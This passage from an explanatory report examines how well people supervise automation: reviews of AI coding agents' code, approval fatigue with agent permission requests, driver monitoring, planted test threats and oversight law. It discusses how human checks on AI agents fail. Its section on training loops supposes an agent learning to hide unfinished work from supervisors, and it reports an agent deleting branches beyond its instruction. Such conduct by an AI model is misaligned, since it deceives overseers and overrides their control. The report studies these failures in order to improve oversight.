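| The person tested for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| The person produced a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In most of these cases, people had checked the code further, but not in a way that could have exposed the error. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code handled approved charges and cancellations correctly but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, nor would a careful test of cancellations. To find the error, a person had to think of entering a charge with an equal refund and know that the total should be zero, or notice the mistake while reading the code.

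Some participants left this thinking to the agent by asking it to check its own work or write the tests. An agent's tests can be useful, but the supervisor still needs to know what they leave out.

In the second round, people resolved 51% of the silent defects, compared with 28% in the first. They checked beyond the automatic tests about as often as before (about 91% of the time, compared with 92%), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. The results they saw between rounds may have helped by showing that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. One participant suspected "a trap in the questions" and began to check more thoroughly. Practice could also explain some of the gain. At work, programmers rarely get a list of the defects they missed.

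People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check more carefully, and that a single success may undo the effect.

The evidence for that explanation is thin, although it would fit the research on complacency. The 1 in 11 comes from only six people. The two groups also faced different mixtures of tasks. The difference remained after adjusting for difficulty, but that adjustment is rough with so few cases. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, people should have gone back to resolving about 39% of silent defects, the rate before the visible failure in the same round, but they resolved only 9%. Perhaps a success straight after a failure makes people more trusting than they were at the start, but chance could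 also have produced much of the gap.

Overall, 40% of silent defects that came after a visible failure were resolved (14 of 35), no better than the rate for those that came before it. However, the resolved cases in the two smaller groups add up to 13, and a difference of one case would matter in a group of 11.

### Why typing and gaze reveal little

An employer might measure programmers' activity to find out whether they were really reviewing an agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded keystrokes, cursor movements, gaze, heart rate and breathing to see whether any of these measures distinguished the people who found a defect from those who missed it.

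Typing speed, cursor speed and cursor distance did not distinguish people who resolved a silent defect from those who didn't. Those who resolved it spent a larger share of the task without typing, 62% compared with 43%. Someone who types steadily may be rerunning the same uninformative example or telling the agent to "check the code", while someone who has stopped may be reading the requirements or working out what a refund should do. A pause is only a weak sign of thought, though, because the person may also be daydreaming.

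Gaze was a misleading sign of how well people were checking. Across all the silent-defect tasks, people's eyes came to rest on fewer points per minute when they resolved the defect (147) than when they did not (167). Sixteen people resolved one of their two defects and missed the other. When the researchers compared each of these people's two tasks, the result reversed, with about seven more resting points per minute in the task where the person succeeded. The first difference may therefore have reflected differences between people more than how well they were checking. Many of Victor's test-track drivers hit an obstacle they had looked at, which also showed that gaze is a poor guide to what a person has understood.

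Heart rate and breathing did not separate successes from failures either.

Time was a better sign. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They must have spent part of the extra five minutes repairing the code after finding the error, so the figures exaggerate how much longer they spent looking. Time is also of little use for comparing reviews of different tasks. People spent 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, where one person in 12 succeeded, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where nine in 12 did. A manager could learn something from a review that took half as long as usual for similar work, but not from whether a review met a fixed minimum time.

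People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. The 16 people who succeeded in one task and missed the error in the other rated their thoroughness 0.9 points higher, on a five-point scale, in the task where they succeeded. However, they gave these ratings after finishing, so finding and fixing an error may have made them feel more thorough.

### Approval fatigue

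Step approval lets the supervisor stop a harmful action before it happens, so it might seem safer than inspection. But it also produces a stream of requests, nearly all harmless. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying close attention to these requests after seeing many of them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users had also arranged to see fewer requests. About half of command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission requests.

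If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect supervisor will approve 99.9% of requests, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. Somebody has to plant dangerous requests to find out whether people notice them.

Anthropic studied how people review an AI agent's permission requests by having 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

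Late in a session, the testers were hardly more likely to refuse a dangerous command than ordinary users are to refuse any request, which they do about 3% of the time. The comparison is rough because the people and the work differ, but it suggests that the testers were by then approving commands almost automatically.

Other features of the study could make people look like worse reviewers than they are. The testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, and people paid to complete a coding project may see permission requests as an obstacle. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check. Simon Willison, a software developer, wants more independent confirmation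 of the company's security claims, but in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real".

Even an attentive supervisor can miss a dangerous step, because it does not always look dangerous. Willison describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running its tests. The download command looks routine but could run a program that steals data. In other cases, the danger depends on what the user meant. Anthropic describes an agent that was told to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, and tried to delete copies on a shared server. To catch this, a supervisor would have to understand the command and also notice that it went further than the instruction.

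Experienced users check individual steps less but interrupt more. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's account of a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026. Interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns over the same range of experience.

Experienced users may be making a sensible change of method by letting the agent work and stepping in when it seems to be going wrong, instead of approving every command. But the figures do not show whether these users catch more mistakes. Users who have switched off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so some interruptions merely replace refusals. Users may also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds. The rise in automatic approval need not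 mean growing trust. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that Claude Code asks for every approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued that overseeing agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. They consider this a more fundamental problem than tiresome requests. Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

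They argue that few people can keep up the work of supervising an agent. The supervisor has to follow a plan of many steps, judge each request as an expert would, and foresee its consequences, while also trying to get some work done. People therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep their knowledge fresh, so experts get rusty, and beginners who delegate from the start may never become experts. Both then find it harder to judge the agent's next piece of work, and depend more on the agent.

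Mitchell and colleagues add a second feedback loop, through the agents' training. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback, and they may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. But a tired supervisor approves anything that reads well, including poor plans that an alert one would reject. Training on those approvals would reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next supervisor even less critical. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval is a poor measure of the quality of the work.

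When an agent is trained on a supervisor's approvals, the result could depend on how often the supervisor finds what the agent hides. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent has left part of a task undone. If its report discloses the gap, the supervisor approves the work half of the time. If the report hides the gap, the supervisor approves the work unless he or she finds it. A supervisor who finds 80% of hidden gaps will approve only 20% of the reports that hide one, so training will favour honest reports. Training will favour concealment if the supervisor finds fewer than half. That would happen if people found hidden gaps as often as Dissanayake's participants resolved silent defects, which was 39% of the time.

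This argument's premise that oversight takes skill has better support than its claim that delegation destroys skill. Dissanayake and colleagues found that better programmers caught more defects, which supports the premise. For the claim about delegation, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's own reports and on early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, neither of which measures how well anybody reviews code. Studies of pilots and doctors are suggestive but leave other explanations open. If delegation quickly ruined people's ability to review, frequent users of agents should have missed more defects than other people of similar skill. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between experience with agents and success, but their 36 participants were too few to rule one out, and frequent users may have started with other advantages.

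The training loop is still a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as one, although there is evidence for some of its links, such as people's preference for AI models that flatter them. Developers can weaken the loop by training on signals that do not depend on a tired user, such as whether the code runs correctly or what a fresh expert thinks of it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that developers can use human approval in training if they compare it with independent measures of how well people are reviewing. Tests can only partly replace human approval, because a silent defect is by definition one that the tests do not catch.

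Some people expect users to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to learn their weaknesses. The improvement in Dissanayake's second round suggests that people can learn quickly when somebody shows them their mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary work, where mistakes may go unnoticed for months.

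### When selective review makes sense

A more basic objection to the argument is that supervisors should not try to check everything. Reading every line would use up the time the agent saved, and by the rule for when checking is worthwhile, unimportant or easily reversible work may deserve only a glance. The 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they checked more when a mistake would be serious, and less when they were in a hurry or the AI had been doing well.

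Claude Code users seem to be similarly selective. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. It makes sense to concentrate on plans, because changing one can save hours of misdirected work, whereas most individual commands do little harm. Many of the rejected plans may have been sound but not what the user wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect errors. It does show that people who approve nearly every command still make decisions.

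Selective review works only if the supervisor selects the right things. In Dissanayake's experiment, one task in three had a silent defect, and resolving it took about five extra minutes, including the repair. If the extra time always led to success, it would be worth spending whenever a missed defect wasted more than about 15 minutes. If only one task in 100 had a silent defect, that threshold would rise to 500 minutes. Programmers who check real code less than these participants did could therefore be acting sensibly.

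The participants had little to lose, so a quick check was a reasonable choice for them too. But somebody who knowingly accepts a risk to save time should report some doubt about the result. Most of the people who missed a defect were confident that their code met every requirement, even though the instructions had warned them about the limits of the checks. They thought there was little risk, so they were not knowingly accepting one. In the interviews, too, some people knew that they were skipping checks, while others realised only later, when something went wrong. One began to check properly only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist.

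There is therefore a strong case for advising people to review selectively, but a weaker one that they actually do. The case for selective review is strongest when failures are easy to see or reverse. It is weakest for silent defects, because the usual cues for deciding where to look, such as a passing test or a tidy explanation, are the same whether or not the code is right.

### How far this resembles a long watch

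Step approval resembles Mackworth's clock test. The supervisor sees a long series of similar events, almost all harmless, and gets little feedback about the ones that matter. In both Anthropic's study and the clock test, detection was worse later in the session. Anthropic did not report how often the same testers refused harmless commands (false alarms), so readers cannot tell whether the testers began to require stronger evidence before refusing a command or their attention lapsed.

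One difference is that a permission request stays on the screen until somebody answers it, and Broadbent's review suggests that detections should not decline in that case. If the decline in Anthropic's study is real, a likely reason is that people learn from each harmless request to expect another, and answer before reading it. The decline would then be closer to complacency than to fatigue, despite its name.

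Inspecting finished code is less like keeping a watch. The programmer can set the pace, like a doctor reading a mammogram, and can go back to any line. Observers on a watch usually get worse over time, but Dissanayake's participants did better in the second half of the session. They also had to imagine what might be wrong and devise a test that would reveal it, whereas Mackworth's observers knew exactly what a signal looked like and only had to notice it. A break may help someone who has just clicked through 50 requests, but it will not make a programmer think of an overlooked test, such as one for refunds.

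## Ways of keeping supervisors effective

Remedies for poor supervision have to suit the failure that caused it, and they may change people's behavior in ways their designers did not intend.

Carmakers rely mainly on warnings, which come only after a driver has stopped paying attention. In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter (2018) looked for ways to prevent these lapses. They surveyed influential research on automation in driving and other fields and sorted its recommendations into six areas.

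| Solution area | Example | Main failure it acts on | Share of studies that addressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Sell no car that needs watching | All of them | Under 5% |
| Reduce its length or scope | Return the wheel to the driver at intervals | Lapses of attention, fading skill | About 50% |
| Change how the role feels | Let driver and car steer together | Passive watching | Under 20% |
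| Train, select or reward people | Give points for good driving | Too little checking | About 50% |
| Support the driver's thinking | Show what the car has detected | Wrong expectations | About 70% or more |
| Use the surroundings | Make warnings depend on the traffic | Warnings that drivers learn to ignore | About 70% or more |

The last column shows how often the studies discussed each remedy, and a widely discussed remedy may still work badly. About half of the studies discussed training, selection or rewards, for instance, but in Victor's test-track experiment, 16 of the 60 drivers who took a lesson on the car's limits still crashed.

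Displays have a better chance of correcting wrong expectations. In one experiment that Cabrall and colleagues cite, drivers benefited from a continuous display of the gap to the car ahead and how fast it was closing, which made the limits of the cruise control visible. But if the sensors have missed a stopped lorry, the display will show an empty lane. The driver would have to look away from the road and notice that the lorry was missing from the screen.

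### Monitoring the driver

A driver monitoring system estimates whether the driver is paying attention. The simplest kind measures only the twisting force on the steering wheel, and a weight hung from the rim may produce the same reading.

A gaze camera tracks the driver's face and estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. Ford's software divides the view from the driver's seat into zones, such as the windscreen, the central screen and the footwells, and counts the driver as attentive only when their gaze is in the windscreen zone. A timer starts when the driver looks away.

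According to the NTSB, a Ford driver who looks at the instruments for five seconds gets a message there, then a chime three seconds later. A driver who looks anywhere else off the road gets both at once. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 miles an hour or to a complete stop.

Older systems could take much longer to slow the car after the first warning. Cabrall and colleagues timed the warnings in owners' videos of Teslas from about 2016 and 2017, and found that the car began to slow down only 30 seconds after the first one. At 70 miles an hour, it would have travelled about 940 metres in that time.

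Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, sets stricter limits for its top rating than Ford used in the two BlueCruise cars that crashed in 2024.

| Driver's behavior | Ford's system in 2024 | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No alert | Alert after a total of 10 seconds in any 30 |
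| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

A three-second limit would have alerted the San Antonio driver at least ten seconds before impact instead of eight. The limit on repeated looks might also have helped, but that depends on whether he looked at the road for two seconds at a stretch between his longer glances away.

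Stricter limits also produce more warnings, many of them for harmless glances, and drivers learn to satisfy whatever the sensor measures. A two-second rule is harder to satisfy while inattentive than a 0.2-second rule or one that accepts a nudge of the wheel, because the driver must at least face the road long enough to see something.

Even a perfect gaze camera would measure only where the eyes point, so monitoring works best against sleep and long looks away, and worst against misplaced trust. Sleep is still a problem. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a Democratic member of Congress urged NHTSA in September 2026 to act on misuse of Tesla's systems.

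### Taking the traffic into account

Looking away for two seconds matters much more behind a braking car than on an empty motorway. A system that treats both situations alike will warn either too often or too late. A contextual system combines the driver's gaze with information about the road, such as whether the car is about to leave its lane or hit something.

In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) tested this idea with the usual roles reversed. The person drove, and the car took over only when a gaze camera indicated that the person was distracted. Distraction alone was enough in one version, while in the other the car also had to predict that it would leave the road or collide.

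The researchers compared both versions with ordinary driving and with supervising an automated car. Each of 91 students drove a desktop simulator for less than three minutes while also doing a number-memory task on a laptop. A fallen tree blocked the road after about a minute, and a stalled motorcycle after about two. The automation was programmed to drive straight into both. The researchers excluded two students, so the results cover 89.

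| Arrangement | Time rated as distracted | Result at the two obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Car drives, person's hands off the wheel | 76% | No response in 12 of 26 cases |
| Car drives, person keeps a hand on the wheel | 74% | No response in 4 of 26 cases |
| Person drives, car takes over on distraction | 52% | 12 collisions in 52 cases |
| Person drives, car takes over on distraction and danger | 56% | 33 collisions in 50 cases |
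| Person drives alone | 53% | No collisions in 24 cases |

Adding information about the traffic made the system much less intrusive, cutting the share of time the car was in control from 56% to 17%. Drivers who could see when the system was active liked it better. Cabrall and colleagues conclude that the change did not make driving less safe, since people spent about as little time off the road in both versions.

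The collisions do not support that conclusion, although they are hard to interpret. In 19 of the 45 collisions with the backup systems, drivers tried to avoid the obstacle but failed to get control back from the car. Another 18 came from faults in the experimental software, and a programming error had also changed the time limits for judging distraction. The study shows that drivers may prefer a contextual system, but does not establish whether one would prevent crashes. The reversed roles also create a danger that the car will keep control just when an alert driver needs it.

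The benefit of keeping a hand on the wheel is uncertain too. It appeared only at the first obstacle, where ten of the 13 hands-off drivers did nothing, compared with two of the 13 who had a hand on the wheel. At the second obstacle, two in each group did nothing. People in a three-minute simulation may have been unsure whether they were allowed to intervene, and having a hand on the wheel may have made it clear that they were. In Victor's test-track study, after half an hour in a real car, holding the wheel made no measurable difference.

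### Keeping the person in the task

Breaks can counter the decline in performance over a watch. Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour's rest. European rules normally limit airport staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. Very short pauses may help less. In Robison's experiments, people without feedback got worse despite a ten-second pause every minute or two.

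Rotation suits airport screening because each bag is a separate problem, so a new screener doesn't need to have seen the previous one. It is harder in a control room, where a new supervisor needs time to learn what the process has been doing, as Bainbridge's operators did before a shift, and it is impossible for a lone driver.

The car can instead hand control back to the driver from time to time. Cabrall and colleagues describe an experiment from 1996 in which people monitored an automated task better after doing it by hand for a while. In another experiment, control alternated every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles, but only by working harder and favouring one part of the task. In a driving study, drivers controlled the car better after handovers on a fixed schedule than after handovers triggered when they had looked away for too long, probably because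 they could prepare for the scheduled ones. However, drivers can also plan their phone use around a predictable schedule.

Shared control avoids handovers because the driver never stops driving. In one design, the steering wheel pushes gently towards the path the car has calculated, but the driver has to add some force to follow it. In simulator tests, drivers drove more safely and steered more steadily. The driver keeps practising and can feel the calculated path through the wheel, which should help with fading skill and poor awareness.

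A milder form lets the car wander slightly within its lane and yield easily when the driver steers. The NTSB cites research in which this kept drivers more engaged, because they could feel that the steering was imperfect. This helps only in systems that require hands on the wheel. Don Norman went further in 2007, suggesting that a car could control itself precisely while giving the driver a feeling of "loose, wobbly controllability".

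Norman's idea could reduce complacency without making the car less capable, but buyers may prefer a competitor's smoother car, and drivers can't learn when the car will fail from a wobble unrelated to real danger. They would learn more if the car wobbled more as the estimated uncertainty in its sensor data rose, but this would not warn them of an obstacle the sensors had missed completely.

### Planted test cases

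Airports use threat image projection to make rare events common without adding any danger. Software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button on seeing a threat. Whether the screener catches or misses the picture, a message on the screen then identifies it as a test, and the screener can look again at the real bag.

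Inserting test threats into a screener's work addresses several causes of missed signals at once. It gives the screener something to find, provides feedback and makes threats less rare in the screener's experience. The last effect matters because people are more likely to miss rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in artificial images of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In later work by Wolfe's group, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people less likely to miss rare ones afterwards.

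The formula for the best response criterion shows why. Suppose a screener has a sensitivity (d′) of 3 and treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

| Bags that appear to contain a threat | Best criterion (c) | Threats detected | False alarms per 1,000 harmless bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.6 | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 1 in 50 | 1.3 | 58% | 3 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.73 | 78% | 13 |

Real screeners know that missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag, so they would detect more threats than this at every rate. But more frequent tests should still make them readier to report a threat, which also leads to more needless searches.

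Planted cases also make it easier to measure how many errors a supervisor catches. If a machine errs once in 500 jobs, a supervisor has to check about 50,000 jobs to encounter 100 errors. Planting an error in every fiftieth job reduces that to 5,000. Since the employer knows the right answer to each planted case, it can also reward the supervisor for each catch.

People may adapt to the tests as well. If one bag in 50 contains a test image and one in a million a real threat, a screener will see 20,000 tests for every real threat. A screener who spots a bomb therefore has good reason to think it is another test, so airports must insist on a second look each time. Screeners may also learn to recognise the images in the library, or the slightly unnatural way the software inserts them. Their scores would then rise even though they were no better at finding real bombs.

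Planting errors transfers well to work that people can check before it takes effect, such as medical scans, documents and code, provided that somebody removes every planted error afterwards. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands used this method, but as a study rather than a routine safeguard. The method is harder to apply to driving, because testers can safely plant a stopped lorry only in a simulator, and the driver will know that it is a simulator.

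### Asking for help only when the machine needs it

Driverless taxis change the supervisor's role more radically, because no person watches the road all the time. When a Waymo taxi meets a situation its software cannot resolve, it sends a question and its camera views to a remote worker. The worker might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round an obstacle. The car's software still steers, brakes and avoids collisions.

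This replaces the long watch with a series of short tasks. It also lets one person help many cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

Remote assistance depends on the car detecting its own problems, because a car that has missed a stopped lorry will not request help. If the 5,000-mile car described earlier had no driver, it would have to detect at least 96% of its problems early enough to stop safely, just to match the crash rate of human drivers. Remote assistance is therefore an option only for cars that are already good at detecting their own limits.

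Remote workers also start without knowing what has been happening. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, asked a remote worker whether a stopped school bus had its warning signals on. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The worker had been paying attention but misjudged an unfamiliar scene.

Many cars can also need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights failed across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some asked for confirmation first. The requests piled up, and cars waiting for answers blocked streets. If one car in ten in a fleet of 3,000 asks for help at once, 70 workers have 300 requests to answer. A company that plans for the average number of requests can therefore have too few workers when one cause affects the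 whole fleet.

### Skipping partial automation

Waymo's approach grew out of an early experience with supervisors. In 2012 Google's car project lent automated cars to employees from outside the team for their motorway commutes. The employees had agreed to watch the road at all times because the software was at an early stage, but cameras in the cars showed that they soon stopped. The project's monthly report for October 2015 described one employee who, at 65 miles an hour, turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone.

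Google concluded that people trust a partly automated system very quickly once they see it work, and that better warnings would not solve the problem. It dropped its motorway product and set out to build a car that needed no driver. Banks and colleagues reached a similar view after watching videos of people using Tesla's Autopilot. Cabrall and colleagues report that Banks's team suggested people are properly protected only if they either drive, with the car helping with at most one of steering and speed control, or take no part in driving at all.

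Google's decision was reasonable on this evidence, but Waymo did not open a fully driverless service to the general public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. A company with less money could hardly have waited so long. The decision spared customers from supervising, but the company's own staff still spent years supervising test cars from the driving seat. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe showed that paid supervisors can fail in the same way.

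Supporters of gradual introduction argue that an imperfect system can save lives while engineers improve it, and that selling it pays for that work and provides data on rare situations. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in 2016 that Autopilot, when used correctly, was already safer than a person driving without it, so it would be wrong to hold it back for fear of bad press or lawsuits.

The argument about lives depends on a safety benefit that crash studies have so far not found. Automatic emergency braking prevents crashes, but a carmaker can fit it without automating the steering. The argument about data is stronger, but a company can collect much of that data while people drive by hand, by recording what the software would have done.

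Companies can also introduce automation gradually by location. Waymo's cars did all the driving from the start, but only in one suburban area, and the company added more difficult places later. This limits the harm from early mistakes without asking customers to watch the car. Partial automation is easier to justify in office work than on the road, because people can check a draft at their own pace and correct most errors before they matter.

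### What the rules require

United Nations Regulation No. 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers partial automation in cars under the name "driver control assistance systems". The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, give increasingly urgent warnings if not, and slow to a stop if the driver does not respond. The first version required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Amendments have since allowed hands-free driving on motorways and manoeuvres that the system starts by itself, such as lane changes, so monitoring now relies more on the camera that tracks the driver's gaze.

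Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to have systems that warn distracted drivers, and since July 2026 it has required them in all new cars. These systems also work when people drive by hand.

The United States has no such standard. After investigating the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 driving. The systems should warn about short glances that add up over time and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it. The NTSB also asked for:

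- guidelines from the Department of Transportation on maximum speeds and on designs that keep drivers engaged
- compulsory recording of when a Level 2 system was on and what warnings it gave
- automatic notification of the manufacturer after a serious crash
- changes to BlueCruise that keep emergency braking switched on and discourage speeding

The NTSB can investigate and recommend but cannot make rules. It sent its letters on 14 April 2026 and asked for replies within 90 days. NHTSA had already told the NTSB that SAE International showed little interest in helping to write a standard for driver monitoring, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to write one alone. But in 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider requiring crash recorders to store data on partial automation.

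NHTSA's visible response has been research. In April 2026, it sought approval for an experiment on how drivers interact with Level 2 systems that monitor them (NHTSA, 2026). In June, it proposed testing a contextual monitoring system, which would combine gaze with measures such as heart rate, how the driver handles the car and whether the driver has glanced at hazards. According to National Law Review's *NHTSA Initiates the Process for a Contextual Driver Monitoring System Study* (2026), the plan is for 48 people to each make four ten-minute drives in a simulator while reading out numbers from a tablet, with an emergency during the last drive.

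The study should show whether a contextual system gives better-timed and less annoying warnings. Each person drives for 40 minutes, so the study cannot show how people adapt over a month, the period in which drivers in earlier trials learned to satisfy their cars' reminders.

Outside driving, the best-known requirement is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

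Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

### Whether people can do what the rules demand

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, made a broader objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what most of the policies demand, such as reliably spotting a wrong recommendation. The policies may then do harm, because a person's presence makes a faulty system look acceptable. Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed kind of oversight works before using it. The public should also have a chance to review the evidence, he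 argued.

Madeleine Clare Elish described a related danger in *Moral crumple zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even when the operator had little control over what happened. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

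Companies sometimes share the blame. The NTSB also criticised Uber, and the jury in the Key Largo case held Tesla partly responsible. The Tempe operator did deserve some of the blame, since she had not been watching the road. But a company that can expect its supervisors to take most of the blame has less reason to make their job manageable.

Most of Victor's drivers avoided the obstacle, so Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong if it means that they catch nothing. Even a supervisor who misses a third of a machine's errors can be worth having if those errors are rare enough. But most rules require a person to be present without requiring anyone to measure how many errors that person catches.

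*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions for effective supervision proposed by Sterz and colleagues. The supervisor must be able to change the outcome, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. These conditions help to locate weaknesses in supervision. For example, a Level 2 driver can always brake, but may not know that the car has missed something, and may see less reason to watch as the months pass.

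Faas and colleagues also asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. The groups had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and concentrate on borderline cases. Faas and colleagues used these workshops and research on job satisfaction to develop 12 suggestions for making oversight more engaging, but they did not test whether the suggestions help people find more errors.

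Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, answer Green and Elish more directly. They define oversight as deliberate work by people who are assigned to it, trained for it and given authority, and they judge it by how much it reduces harm. They also divide the work among several layers of people. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer looks for patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer can order changes to the system. A developer with monthly totals may notice a fault that no radiologist could see in a single scan. This arrangement also places some of the responsibility on people above the radiologist.

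Adding layers of oversight can also weaken each layer if everyone assumes that someone else is checking. Gaube and colleagues encountered this risk when they applied their framework to hiring, where two people were formally responsible for oversight but neither had a clearly defined role. The framework helps an organisation find such gaps on paper, but Gaube and colleagues tried it on four kinds of work without measuring whether it reduced harm.

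Their definition would satisfy much of Green's objection if organisations had to produce the measurements it implies. One way to get these measurements for scans, documents and code is to plant errors in them. When supervisors catch too little or cannot keep up, as may happen with many AI agents working together, Gaube and colleagues suggest building limits into the system before anyone uses it.
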